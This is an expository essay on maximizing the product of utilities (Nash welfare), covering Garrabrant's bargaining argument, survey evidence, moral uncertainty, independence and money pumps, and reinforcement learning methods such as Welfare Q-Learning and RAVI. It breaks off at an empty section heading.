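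Suppose we know the probabilities and the zero points, we can choose options by lottery, and some option gives everyone positive utility. Garrabrant shows that we can then scale the utilities so that the utilitarian and the egalitarian can both choose Nash's option, the one with the largest product of utilities, weighted by the probabilities. These scales set everyone's utility at that option to exactly 1. On them, the option also has the highest average utility, so the utilitarian can't do better. The egalitarian can't do better either, because an option that lifted the worst-off person above 1 would put everyone above 1, and the average would then be above 1 too.

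Garrabrant originally claimed that this agreement picks out an almost unique option, but corrected the claim after Caspar Oesterheld questioned it in the comments. In the counterexample, three equally likely people have utilities a, b and c, with a ≤ 1 and b² + c² ≤ 1. If we shrink the first person's scale enough, that person is worst off almost regardless of what the others get, so the egalitarian rule only requires a = 1. We can then choose the other two scales so that the utilitarian rule selects any point on the arc where b and c are both positive, such as (0.6, 0.8) or (0.8, 0.6). Maximizing the product selects only the point where both are about 0.71.

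The problem can't arise with two people. With more, Garrabrant restores uniqueness by also requiring everyone to end up with the same utility. If everyone has a utility of 1 and no option has a higher average, then no option can have an average logarithm above zero, because the average of the logarithms is never more than the logarithm of the average. The option that gives everyone 1 has an average logarithm of zero, so it must be the one that maximizes the product.

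I find it hard to see this as an argument that should move a committed utilitarian.

We derive the scales from the answer, so "everyone is at 1" describes the choice of units, not how well off anybody is. A utilitarian who thinks that Ann really gains ten times as much as Bob from the same money would reject these scales. The argument is stronger for somebody who has no view about the scales and finds both doctrines appealing.

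### What people choose when asked

Philosophers usually test such rules on a few hand-picked cases. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, generated cases systematically and asked people in the United States to judge them. Each scenario had three groups of equal size and three proposals from a health department. In one of them, the proposals would cut the cost of a medical visit for the three groups by these amounts:

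| Proposal | Savings in dollars | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51, 1, 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1, 101, 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51, 51, 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours proposal two and the product favours proposal three. Participants had to pick "the best compromise". Other scenarios were about days of waiting, minutes of travel or years of life.

Of 3,239 people who took a qualifying test on reading charts, 646 passed. The main experiment had four groups of 102 participants, and every participant judged four scenarios. One group saw a chart in which the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area, one saw a chart in which the proposal with the largest product filled the largest volume, one saw both charts, and one saw neither. The next table covers the 18 scenarios on which the two rules disagreed, with 216 responses per group.

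| Charts shown | Chose the product's option | Chose the sum's option | Chose the remaining option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 76% | 12% | 12% |
| Volume | 67% | 18% | 15% |
| Both | 73% | 11% | 16% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% | 29% |

The charts probably didn't steer people towards the product, since support for it was highest with the chart designed to display sums. But the charts helped people understand the task. Without them, people picked the right option only 42% of the time even when both rules favoured the same one, compared with 33% for guessing.

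These results are better evidence against the plain sum than for the product. Moore and colleagues also tested a sum with a penalty for inequality. When the penalty's weight was 0.2 or 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, this sum never disagreed with the product on the scenarios they reanalysed, so their data can't show which of the two better fits people's choices. They don't think participants were multiplying in their heads. The wording of the question also matters, because someone asked for the best compromise may choose differently from someone asked for the best outcome.

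The product and the weighted sum often agree. They disagreed on 0.8% of possible scenarios when each outcome was 1, 51 or 101, and on about 17% when outcomes could be any whole number from 1 to 101. Moore and colleagues estimate that the rules disagree on 0.7% of comparisons from the Moral Machine, a survey about whom a self-driving car should save, and on 15% of the moral dilemmas in the Value Kaleidoscope dataset.

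### Several values in one mind

Moore and colleagues point out that the same formulas could settle a conflict inside one person, such as someone who craves a burger but worries about animals, though the same assumptions might not hold. Garrabrant's agent has this kind of conflict, since two thirds of it wants to save the world and one third wants to play video games. Choosing the split that maximizes the weighted product gives games a third of its time. But suppose the agent could be in any of five equally likely worlds, numbered 1 to 5, and an hour of effort does five times as much good in world 5 as in world 1. The world-saving part would then prefer the agent to play games in worlds where effort achieves little and work in worlds where it achieves a lot.

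If the agent maximizes the weighted product of total good done and total time spent playing, it spends all its time playing in worlds 1 and 2 and all its time working in worlds 3, 4 and 5. Overall, it spends 40% of its time on games, more than before. Yet an agent in world 5 never plays, and it gets no enjoyment from the games it would have played in world 1.

Garrabrant solves this by splitting the desire to play into five components, one for each world, with a weight of 1/15 each. The share of time spent on saving the world is then 0, ½, ⅔, ¾ and ⅘ in worlds 1 to 5, so at least a fifth of the time goes to games in every world. The split is needed because the product protects only what the designer lists as a component. If play is a single component that totals the time spent on games across all five worlds, that total can stay high while games disappear from three of them.

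Fairness is a plausible reason for this split, because each possible version of the agent cares about playing in its own world and would lose out from another version's bargain. It is a weaker reason for balancing two values that one agent holds at the same time, since a value can't refuse a deal or be wronged by one. The remaining part of Nash's case is that the two values may lack a common unit. An agent that can't say how many hours of play are worth a small chance of saving the world has no exchange rate to use in a weighted sum. If it can say, and it decides the games aren't worth that chance, then by its own values it should give them up.

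Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine this question for a person unsure which moral theory is true. They treat the theories as bargainers, each weighted by the person's confidence in it. They admit that the bargaining is only a metaphor, and that there is no obvious fact about what would happen if two theories failed to agree. Plant's *Wheeling and dealing* (2022) explores the same metaphor by giving each theory a share of the person's resources in proportion to the person's confidence in it.

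One difficulty with using a product is that the best choice depends on how a person groups their decisions. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny is equally confident in two theories and faces two choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can donate to preventing human extinction or to helping the homeless. According to a utilitarian theory, killing the one is slightly better and preventing extinction is much better. According to common-sense morality, killing is much worse and helping the homeless is slightly better. If Jenny applies Nash's rule to each choice separately, she tosses a fair coin for both, and the average result scores 0 under each theory, on a scale from −10 to 10. If she considers the choices together, she lets the two die and donates to preventing extinction, which scores 9 under both. If she maximizes an equally weighted sum instead, she chooses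 this compromise either way.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other example is James, who is dividing a charitable budget between poverty and animal welfare and doesn't know which matters more. Many people in his position want to split the money. A weighted sum supports a split only if the returns to spending diminish or every division scores the same, whereas Nash's rule supports one even when returns are constant. But Nash's rule multiplies average scores, so it scores giving each cause half the budget the same as tossing a coin to decide which cause gets all of it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would be just as happy with the coin toss. They tentatively conclude that bargaining between theories is worse than at least one version of the weighted sum.

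## Should the product be taken before or after averaging over chance?

Neither order is right for every decision. An agent that averages first protects each component's average score, but every possible outcome may still leave some component at zero. Multiplying first makes the agent judge each outcome separately, so it may choose a policy that is worse on average for every component. Averaging first also violates one of the axioms of expected utility theory, and an agent that does it can lose money unless it sticks to its earlier plans.

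### Three objectives

Suppose a policy can lead to several outcomes, each with its own component scores. To find the welfare of averages, the agent averages each component over the outcomes and then takes the geometric mean of those averages. Nash's bargaining rule works this way. To find the average welfare, the agent takes the geometric mean within each outcome and then averages the results. A third objective, the average logarithm, uses the logarithm of the product in place of the geometric mean. With two components, and with E for the average over chance, the three are:

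- welfare of averages: √(E[x₁] × E[x₂])
- average welfare: E[√(x₁ × x₂)]
- average logarithm: E[log(x₁ × x₂)]

Fan and colleagues illustrate the first two with a coin flip. One policy gives two users (1, 0) on heads and (0, 1) on tails. Each user averages 0.5, so the welfare of averages is 0.5. The average welfare is 0, because one user gets nothing however the coin lands. A second policy always gives each user 0.5 − ε, where ε is a small positive number. It scores 0.5 − ε on both objectives, which is slightly worse than the first policy on welfare of averages and much better on average welfare. Fan and colleagues maximize average welfare because they don't want to count a policy as fair if it is unfair in every episode and only evens out over many of them.

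*AETDICE* (Kim, Suh and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example in which an agent can choose (9, 1), (4, 4) or (1, 9). The best policy for welfare of averages is to toss a coin between the two lopsided options, which gives averages of (5, 5). The best policy for average welfare is to choose (4, 4) every time. For a weighted sum with unequal weights, the best policy is to choose one of the lopsided options every time.

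The table compares this example with some other gambles. The last column converts the average logarithm back into a geometric mean, so all three columns are on the same scale. A zero there means that the average logarithm is minus infinity.

| Policy | Welfare of averages | Average welfare | Average logarithm, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) for certain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin flip: (9, 1) or (1, 9) | 5 | 3 | 3 |
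| Coin flip: (9, 9) or (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Coin flip: (10, 0) or (0, 10) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip: (10, 10) or (0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Average welfare is never higher than the welfare of averages. This follows from Jensen's inequality: for a function with diminishing returns, the average of the function is at most the function of the average. A policy with an average welfare of 4 therefore has a welfare of averages of at least 4, but average welfare can be low even when the welfare of averages is high.

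The product, its root and its logarithm always rank options the same way when outcomes are certain, but they can rank gambles differently. Averaging products without taking the root rewards the agent for gambling. For example, a coin flip between (6, 6) and (1, 1) has an average product of 18.5, which is higher than the 16 of a guaranteed (4, 4), but its average geometric mean is 3.5, which is lower than 4.

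### Which sacrifices each objective prevents

Maximizing the welfare of averages prevents long-run neglect of any component. If the agent can choose policies by lottery, the strong guarantee applies to each component's average but not to single outcomes. The coin flip between (10, 0) and (0, 10) gives each component an average of 5, but always leaves one of them with 0.

Outcomes in which some component is zero add nothing to average welfare, so maximizing the average discourages them but doesn't rule them out. Suppose an agent can choose between a guaranteed (4, 4) and a gamble with a 1% chance of (500, 500) and a 99% chance of (0, 0). The gamble has an average welfare of 5, compared with 4 for the guaranteed option, so the agent takes it and will almost certainly end up with zero on both components. A high score on one component can't make up for a zero on another within the same outcome,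 but a small chance of a very good outcome can make up for a large chance of a terrible one.

The strong guarantee also disappears if the agent can mix options only by lottery. The average welfare of a lottery always lies between the welfare of its prizes, so mixing never beats the better option. Given a choice between (1, 1) and (0.01, 101), an agent that maximizes average welfare picks the second without mixing. The guarantee can still hold when the agent splits a budget, because a split changes the scores within each outcome.

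The average logarithm is the strictest of the three. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a policy scores minus infinity if any component has any chance of being zero. The agent will therefore choose a policy without that risk whenever one exists, however small its components are. For example, it would take (0.001, 0.001) for certain over a gamble that gives (1,000, 1,000) except for a one-in-a-million chance of (0, 1,000).

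Often no policy avoids the risk, since a car can always crash and a treatment can always fail. Every policy then scores minus infinity, so a one-in-a-million chance of a zero is scored as badly as a certain one. Average welfare doesn't have this problem. If a policy gives (10, 10) except for a one-in-a-million chance of (0, 10), its average welfare is 9.99999, compared with 0 for a policy that always gives (0, 10).

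In practice, researchers change the logarithm near zero. Fan and colleagues add a small constant to each component before taking its logarithm. Kim and colleagues, who apply the logarithm to averages in some of their objectives, replace it below 1 with a parabola that joins it smoothly. The parabola equals −1.5 at zero, where the logarithm would go to negative infinity. As a result, averages of (0, 5) score slightly higher than averages of (1, 1), even though the product was supposed to prevent sacrificing one value entirely for another.

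The average logarithm is the sum of the average logarithms of the two components, so it doesn't depend on whether low scores on different components tend to occur together. In the table, it gives 3 both to the coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9), where one component is always low, and to the one between (9, 9) and (1, 1), where both are low half the time. Average welfare is 3 for the first coin flip and 5 for the second.

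### One outcome or many

How often the agent will use the policy is a good guide to which order to choose. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that processes large numbers of video-editing jobs every day. The company cares about average power use, speed and delay, so it makes sense to average first and then take the product. A patient goes through a course of treatment only once, and a good average over a thousand patients doesn't help the one whose treatment went badly. Here it makes sense to take the product for each outcome before averaging.

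But somebody has to decide what counts as one outcome. Fan and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that buys dessert for a household whose members like different things. Suppose it alternates weekly between two people's favourites. If an outcome is a week, one of them scores zero every time, so average welfare is zero. If an outcome is a month, both do reasonably well, even though the objective is the same.

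Sometimes several periods matter at once. Mertens and colleagues describe three workers who share three tasks involving toxic substances. They score the schedule with curves on which harm rises most steeply at around 25 units a day and 400 units a month. Ignoring random variation, the most skilled worker absorbs 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task, which is safe for one day but adds up to 525 units over a 30-day month. The next most skilled worker would absorb 28 units a day on the same task, so resting the first worker would expose the second to a dangerous daily dose.

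Products raise the same difficulty as these harm curves. A schedule can look fair over a year but include a terrible day for somebody, or keep every day tolerable but slowly harm the same person. Mertens and colleagues conclude that researchers need methods that handle effects over a day, a month and the long run together. The framework in *AETDICE* meets part of this need. It lets the designer apply one curve to the results of each episode, average the outputs, and then apply another curve that favours whichever component has the lowest average.

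### Preferring a lottery to each of its prizes

In the coin flip between (9, 1) and (1, 9), each prize has a welfare of 3, but the welfare of averages is 5. An agent that averages first therefore prefers the coin flip to either prize. An ordinary expected utility maximizer never prefers a lottery to all of its prizes, because it values the lottery at the average value of those prizes, which can't exceed the value of the best one.

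The independence axiom rules this out. As Gustafsson (2022) explains it in *Money-Pump Arguments*, adding the same chance of a third prospect to two options shouldn't change which of them you prefer. Welfare of averages breaks this rule. It ranks (1, 10) above (9, 1), by 3.16 to 3. If each option is replaced with a coin flip that gives the original option on heads and (1, 9) on tails, the first coin flip has averages of (1, 9.5) and scores 3.08, while the second has averages of (5, 5) and scores 5, so making the same change to both options reverses the preference.

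Average welfare satisfies the axiom, because it is an expected utility in which the utility of an outcome is its geometric mean. But it violates unanimity, one of the premises of Harsanyi's theorem. In the example from Fan and colleagues, each user averages 0.5 from the coin flip and 0.5 − ε from the certain option. If the scores are utilities in Nash's sense, both users prefer the coin flip, but an agent that maximizes average welfare still chooses the certain option. A defender could reply that the scores are only rewards, such as completed deliveries, and that nobody has agreed that a 50% chance of one delivery is as good as half a delivery.

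The preference for lotteries is also reasonable when a good can't be divided. If two patients need the same kidney, and a patient scores 1 with it and 0 without, tossing a coin seems fairer than always choosing the first patient. Welfare of averages also ranks the coin toss higher, at 0.5 compared with 0 for the fixed choice. Average welfare is 0 for both options, because one patient goes without the kidney in every outcome.

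### Alice, Bob and the job in California

Garrabrant accepts that his approach breaks the independence axiom, but argues that the axiom is wrong. His example is a married couple, Alice and Bob, who are deciding where to spend the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would move to Boston if these were the only options.

Then Bob hears about a job in California, which he would like much more than either city. For Alice, California is about as good as Boston. They think there is an 80% chance that Bob will get an offer next week, in which case they will go. They agree that if he doesn't get one, they will move to Atlanta, since Bob already has a good chance of getting what he wants most.

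Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these would fit the story:

| City | Alice | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| California | 2 | 10 | 20 |

Without the job, Boston has the higher product, 4 to 3. With an 80% chance of California, falling back on Boston gives Alice an average of 2 and Bob an average of 8.4, for a product of 16.8. Falling back on Atlanta gives them 2.2 and 8.2, for a product of 18.04. The possibility of California has reversed their choice between the other two cities, which violates independence.

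A couple that maximized average welfare would fall back on Boston whatever the odds of the job, because the geometric mean is 2 in Boston and 1.73 in Atlanta. Alice would get nothing in return for Bob's good prospects. That is a defect only if an unrealized chance should count as something Bob received.

### The money-pump worry

The standard objection to breaking the axiom is that it lets others exploit you. In a money pump, as Gustafsson defines it, an otherwise rational agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face.

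Suppose Alice and Bob start with a plan to fall back on Boston. Somebody offers to change the fallback to Atlanta for a small fee. The change raises their product from 16.8 to 18.04, so they pay. A week later, Bob learns that he didn't get the job. If the couple now work out the best choice from scratch, Boston beats Atlanta by 4 to 3, so they pay a second fee to change back. They have then paid two fees to move to Boston, which they could have done for free under their original plan.

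An agent that tosses a coin to choose between (9, 1) and (1, 9) has an even worse problem. Its score is 5 before the toss and 3 once the coin has landed, and another toss would bring it back to 5. If it treats each result as a new decision, it will keep paying to toss again and never act on the result.

Foresight helps only partly. A couple who know they would switch back to Boston won't pay the first fee, but they still can't carry out the plan they like best. They would be willing to pay somebody to make switching impossible, even though people who are better at sticking to plans could follow the same one for free.

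Garrabrant replies that the couple wouldn't pay the second fee, because they don't want to switch. They chose Atlanta knowing that Bob might not get the job, and Bob accepted the worse city in that case in return for a good chance of the best one. If he doesn't get the job, they remember this agreement and go to Atlanta. In the same way, an agent that tossed a coin has to remember the toss and act on the result. Garrabrant calls this being updateless, which means following the policy that looked best before the news arrived. He applies it even to plans the couple never made. If an employer withdrew Bob's offer before the couple had thought about other cities, they could still ask what they would have agreed to in advance and do that.

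This reply stops the pump, because an agent that always carries out its original plan never pays to reverse it. But the reply has to reject what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that the right choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach. The couple can no longer reach California when they choose between Atlanta and Boston, yet it determines where they go. Gustafsson defends the principle and argues that sticking to a plan is not a satisfactory way to escape money pumps.

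One difficulty is that once the job is gone, the couple either prefer Boston and are acting against their own preference, or prefer Atlanta because of a job that nobody is offering any more. Garrabrant accepts the second description, and says that the couple care about fairness across everything that might have happened. That seems coherent, and people who draw lots care about it too, since the loser doesn't usually get to demand another draw. But welfare of averages is then safe only for an agent that reliably remembers its plans. An agent that maximizes average welfare doesn't need to stick to old plans, although if it is learning, it has to keep track of what each component has received so far.

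### A preference or a bargain?

Some critics accept that Alice and Bob might sensibly do all this, but deny that we can learn anything about rational preferences from it. Closed Limelike Curves, a blogger who commented on Garrabrant's argument, points out that a group can have good reasons to use a decision rule that would be irrational as a preference. The members may lack information, for instance, or need a rule that gives them no reason to lie. On this view, Nash's rule is an institution, like a voting system, and calling it a form of rationality misleads people into thinking it competes with expected utility theory. By Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum could count as the group's preference.

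The example of Alice and Bob fits this description well. Bob would still be happier in Boston after losing the job, but he goes to Atlanta because he made a deal. The deal may not even be very good, since both of them might do better by moving to Boston if Bob could compensate Alice in some other way. Garrabrant agrees that they should maximize the sum if they could transfer utility to each other at a fixed rate. He chose a decision as big as where to live because it is hard to compensate somebody for that. He also asks why a single person with conflicting desires can have preferences if a couple can't.

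Another way to defend the axiom is to describe the outcomes in more detail. "Atlanta, after Bob had a good chance at his dream job" is arguably a different outcome from "Atlanta", so a couple who value the two differently haven't violated independence. But the axiom then rules out almost nothing, because one can redescribe almost any pattern of choices to fit it. Both sides can accept that the couple should go to Atlanta, so their disagreement is partly about whether the reason belongs in the description of the outcome or in the rule for combining utilities.

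The objection has more force when the components are one agent's values. Garrabrant thinks that individuals should treat their own conflicting desires as the couple treat each other. But unlike Alice and Bob, an agent's desires for comfort and speed can't hold each other to an agreement, so it is harder to say why the agent should honour a bargain about days that didn't happen. A designer can still have the agent maximize the welfare of averages for practical reasons, if the agent will face the same choice many times and the designer wants it to serve both values over the long run.

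## How does a learning agent maximize Nash welfare?

To maximize Nash welfare within each episode, a learning agent must track how much reward it has collected on each component so far, which ordinary reinforcement learning does not do. It can then get close to the best policy when there are few components, but computation grows quickly as components are added. The task is much easier if the agent averages each component over many episodes before multiplying. Deep networks extend both approaches to larger environments, mostly with weaker guarantees.

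### Rewards that are vectors

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, possibly at random. When several values matter, the reward is a vector with one number for each value. The agent adds up these vectors over an episode, which is one run of the task from start to finish. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the totals.

Peng, Tian and Fain (2023), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, give the example of Robbie, a robot taxi that serves two neighborhoods, A and B. A ride in A earns (1, 0), a ride in B earns (0, 1), and driving between them earns nothing. Robbie starts in A with three time steps left. It can give three rides in A for a total of (3, 0), drive to B and give two rides there for (0, 2), or give one ride in each for (1, 1).

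The balanced plan has the largest product, 1 compared with 0 for the others, but no choice of weights gives it the largest weighted sum. Its weighted sum is at least that of (3, 0) only if the weight on A is at most a third, and at least that of (0, 2) only if the weight on A is at least a half.

The product has to be taken over each neighborhood's total reward, not over the rewards at each step. Every ride earns a reward in only one neighborhood, so the product at each step is zero whatever Robbie does, and Robbie would have nothing to learn from.

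Most reinforcement learning methods depend on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the best available combination of the immediate reward and the expected value of the next state. An agent can use it to work backwards from the end of a task, one step at a time. The agent can ignore the past, because the reward it has already earned adds the same amount to every option.

Maximizing a weighted sum of total rewards is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with a single reward, the weighted sum of the rewards at each step (*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, 2026). A product of totals doesn't split into a contribution from each step, so the Bellman equation no longer works (*Joint Optimization of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Policy Gradient Based Algorithm*, 2021).

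For example, suppose an agent can choose between a future worth (1, 1) and one worth (10, 0). If it has earned nothing so far, (1, 1) is better, with a product of 1 instead of 0. If it has already earned (0, 10), the totals become (1, 11) and (10, 10), and the second future is better, with a product of 100 instead of 11. The best action therefore depends on what the agent has already earned, even when the state and the options are the same.

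### What memory is worth

Fan and colleagues show how much Nash welfare an agent can lose by forgetting who has already received a reward. In their example with n users, a randomly chosen user first gets 1 and the others get nothing. The agent then chooses one user to leave out and gives 1 to everybody else. If it leaves out the user who received the first reward, everyone finishes with 1 and Nash welfare is 1. If it leaves out anybody else, that user finishes with 0, which makes Nash welfare 0.

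The agent is in the same state when it makes its choice, no matter which user was picked at random. A policy based only on the current state is therefore right with probability 1/n, where n is the number of users. Its average welfare is 0.5 with two users and 0.01 with 100, while a policy that also uses what happened in the first step always gets 1.

The loss comes entirely from judging each episode separately. If the forgetful agent chooses at random which user to leave out, each user receives an average of 1/n from the first step and (n − 1)/n from the second, for a total of 1. The agent's welfare of averages is therefore 1, the same as with a perfect memory.

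An agent that cares about each episode can recover the Bellman equation by treating the running total as part of the state. Write s for the state of the environment, R for the vector of totals so far and k for the number of steps left. Ignoring discounting, Peng and colleagues show that the best average welfare V satisfies

V(s, R, k) = the maximum over actions a of E[V(s′, R + r, k − 1)],

where r is the reward vector for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. When no steps are left, V(s, R, 0) is simply the geometric mean of R. The agent can again work backwards one step at a time, but it now needs a separate value for every running total it might have, and there can be a great many of them.

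### Why the best policy is hard to find

Fan and colleagues prove that the problem is hard even if nothing is random and the agent knows exactly how its environment works. They turn an older problem, sharing out items that can't be divided, into a reinforcement learning task. The task has one state for each item. In each state the agent chooses which user gets the item, and the reward is that user's value for it. Each user's total is the value of everything they received, so the policy with the highest Nash welfare also gives the allocation of items with the highest Nash welfare.

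An efficient algorithm for the learning task would therefore solve the sharing problem too. But Euiwoong Lee had already shown that no efficient algorithm can solve the sharing problem unless P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. Under the same condition, Lee showed that for some fixed factor above 1, no efficient algorithm can always come within that factor of the best Nash welfare.

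An agent that remembers each user's total can still miss the best division. Suppose two users both value five items at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. An agent that goes through the list and gives each item to whoever has less so far produces totals of 17 and 13, for a product of 221. The best division gives one user the 8 and the 7 and the other user the rest, so each has 15 and the product is 225. To find it, the agent has to plan how the remaining items will combine.

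Lee's result is about the worst case when the number of users can grow. The problem may be much easier for an agent that has only two or three components, or whose task has more structure than an arbitrary list of items.

### Welfare Q-Learning

Fan and colleagues' own method, Welfare Q-Learning, adapts Q-learning, a standard algorithm. An ordinary Q-learning agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each pair of state s and action a. The number estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and acts well afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, which is below 1, so later rewards count for less.

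In Welfare Q-Learning, each entry in the table is a vector that estimates the future reward of every component. With W for the geometric mean, or any other welfare function, the algorithm works as follows:

1. At the start of an episode, set the running total R to zero for every component, and set a step counter c to zero.
2. With a small probability, take a random action, in order to explore. Otherwise, take the action with the highest W(R + γ^c Q(s, a)), which is the welfare of what the components have already received plus what the table predicts they will receive.
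3. Observe the reward vector r and the next state s′. Find the action a* that has the highest W(γQ(s′, a*)).
4. Update the entry for the action just taken: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a*) − Q(s, a)]. The learning rate α determines how far the entry moves towards the new estimate.
5. Add γ^c r to R, add 1 to c, and continue from s′ until the episode ends.

Suppose the table predicts (6, 1) for one action and (2, 4) for another. An agent without a running total would always take the second, since its product is 8 and the first action's is 6. If the components have already received (0, 5), the totals would be (6, 6) and (2, 9), so Welfare Q-Learning takes the first action. If they have received (5, 0), the totals would be (11, 1) and (7, 4), so it takes the second.

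The running total appears in step 2 but not in step 3. The agent therefore uses the total to choose actions, while the values in the table assume that it will choose without the total from the next state onwards. This mismatch can lead to bad decisions. In the earlier example, the agent can choose between futures worth (1, 1) and (10, 0). The table records (1, 1) as the better future because step 3 leaves out the running total.

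Suppose an earlier action gives rewards of (0, 10) and leads to this state, while an alternative gives (4, 4) and ends the episode. Ignoring discounting, the totals predicted from the table for the first action are (1, 11), a product of 11. The alternative has a product of 16, so the agent takes it. If the agent had taken the first action, it would have reached this state with (0, 10), chosen the future with rewards of (10, 0), and finished with totals of (10, 10), a product of 100.

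### What the convergence theorem promises

Fan and colleagues give a theorem that the table converges for any welfare function if the agent keeps visiting every state and action and lowers its learning rate at a suitable speed. Each entry then equals what the components would receive on average if the agent took that action and afterwards followed the table without memory. They say explicitly that the theorem does not guarantee that the agent's policy is the best one, or even close to it.

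Their proof also has a gap. It relies on the claim that an update always brings two different tables closer together by a factor of γ. This is true in ordinary Q-learning, but it can fail when two actions are almost tied. Suppose in some state one table has (1, 0.51) and (0.5, 1) for the two actions, and another has (1, 0.5) and (0.51, 1).

No entry differs by more than 0.01 between the tables. But the first action has the higher product in the first table, 0.51 to 0.50, and the second action has the higher product in the second table, by the same margin. The update therefore uses (1, 0.51) for the first table and (0.51, 1) for the second, which differ by 0.49 in each component. With γ = 0.9, the updated tables can be 0.44 apart. The table may still converge in most environments, but this argument doesn't prove it.

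### Taxis, gems and swords

The evidence that Welfare Q-Learning is useful comes from experiments in two small simulated worlds. In one, a taxi serves several pairs of pick-up and drop-off points, and each pair is a component. The taxi carries one passenger at a time, and each completed trip earns 30 for that pair. Some pairs are much harder to serve than others. Fan and colleagues let each episode run for 10,000 steps, averaged their results over 50 runs, and compared their algorithm with three others:

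- an agent that maximized a weighted sum, using whichever fixed weights gave the highest Nash welfare in a search
- an agent that used the table from Welfare Q-Learning but ignored the running total
- an agent that rotated between policies, each of which was best for one component, and switched after a fixed number of steps

Welfare Q-Learning had the highest Nash welfare of the four methods. The weighted sum had the highest average reward across pairs but the lowest Nash welfare, because a search for better weights found none that led the taxi to serve every pair. A product is supposed to prevent this sacrifice of some pairs for a higher average.

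The rotating agent did nearly as well as Welfare Q-Learning. Serving one pair for a while and then moving to the next is a good strategy for a taxi, but Fan and colleagues had to search for the best interval, which was 227 steps. The agent that ignored the running total did worse than Welfare Q-Learning on both measures. It could serve every pair only by driving around them all in a loop, whereas an agent with a memory can serve one pair several times before moving on.

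In the other world, an agent collects gold, gems and swords that appear at random on a five-by-five grid. Rotation worked less well here, because an agent looking for gold walks past gems right next to it. Welfare Q-Learning again had the highest Nash welfare, while the agent using the weighted sum largely ignored one type of resource.

Fan and colleagues also used this world to test scale invariance. When every item was worth 10, the agent that maximized a weighted sum tended to neglect swords. They then raised the value of a sword to 50, as an engineer might to correct this, and that agent collected swords and ignored gems. The agent that maximized Nash welfare collected roughly the same mixture in both cases.

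This shows well how sensitive a weighted sum can be, though a value between 10 and 50 might have produced a better balance. Nash welfare is also the main measure used to compare the methods in the experiments, and Welfare Q-Learning is designed to maximize it. Someone who only wanted the most taxi trips would have chosen the weighted sum.

### Getting close to the best policy

Fan and colleagues didn't know how close an efficient algorithm could get to the best Nash welfare. Peng and colleagues answered this for a small number of components. Their algorithm, Reward-Aware Value Iteration (RAVI), uses the Bellman equation with running totals, but rounds each total down to a multiple of a unit u. It starts from the last step, where the welfare of each rounded total is known, and works backwards.

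For any allowed error, a fine enough unit gives a policy whose average welfare is within that error of the best possible. The theorem requires a welfare function smooth enough that a tiny change in the totals can't change welfare by much. The theorem therefore suits a logarithm with a constant added to each component better than the plain product, which changes very steeply near zero.

The running time is at most proportional to

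S² × A × (H/u)ⁿ,

for S states, A actions, H steps in an episode and n components, if no component can earn more than 1 in a step. A naive search through every possible history would take a time that grows exponentially with H, so this is a large improvement for long episodes. The number of components is still in the exponent. With 100 steps and a unit of 1, the bound allows for about 10,000 different running totals with two components and 10 billion with five.

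This is consistent with the hardness result, which lets the number of users grow, but it means the guarantee is practical only for a handful of values.

Peng and colleagues tested RAVI on a version of the taxi problem with a 15-by-15 grid and 100-step episodes. The table gives the average Nash welfare. "Rotation" switches at fixed intervals between policies, each of which is best for one component, and the weighted sum uses equal weights.

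| Components | RAVI | Welfare Q-Learning | Rotation | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

RAVI had an advantage over Welfare Q-Learning because it was given a model of the environment and didn't have to learn by trial and error. Peng and colleagues also describe an extension that explores an unknown environment first, with a guarantee on how much exploration it needs, but they didn't test it. In the experiments, they rounded much more coarsely than their theorem requires, and running the algorithm on a graphics processor made it about 560 times as fast. So RAVI can work outside the settings that the theorem covers, though the evidence is from small grids with no randomness.

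### Averaging first makes the problem easier

Maximizing the welfare of averages avoids most of these difficulties. Agarwal, Aggarwal and Lan (2022), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Non-Linear Scalarization*, describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state over the long run. Write d(s, a) for this frequency. The average reward of component i is then

the sum over all s and a of d(s, a) × rᵢ(s, a),

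which is linear in the frequencies. The frequencies also have to satisfy some linear constraints. None can be negative, they must add up to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it.

The logarithm of the product of these averages is concave, so it has no local peaks apart from the highest one. Maximizing a concave function under linear constraints is a standard problem that computers can solve efficiently. To turn the solution into a policy, the agent takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a) divided by the total frequency of s.

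The best policy is often random, which makes indivisible goods easy to handle. An agent that optimizes only averages can give an item to each of two users with probability ½, which is as good as splitting it in half.

Because the agent can mix policies in this way, the strong guarantee applies to the averages. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) proves a related result. A policy that maximizes the product gives each user at least 1/n of what they would get under a policy that maximizes the lowest average, and in some environments a user gets barely more than this.

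### Learning in an unknown environment

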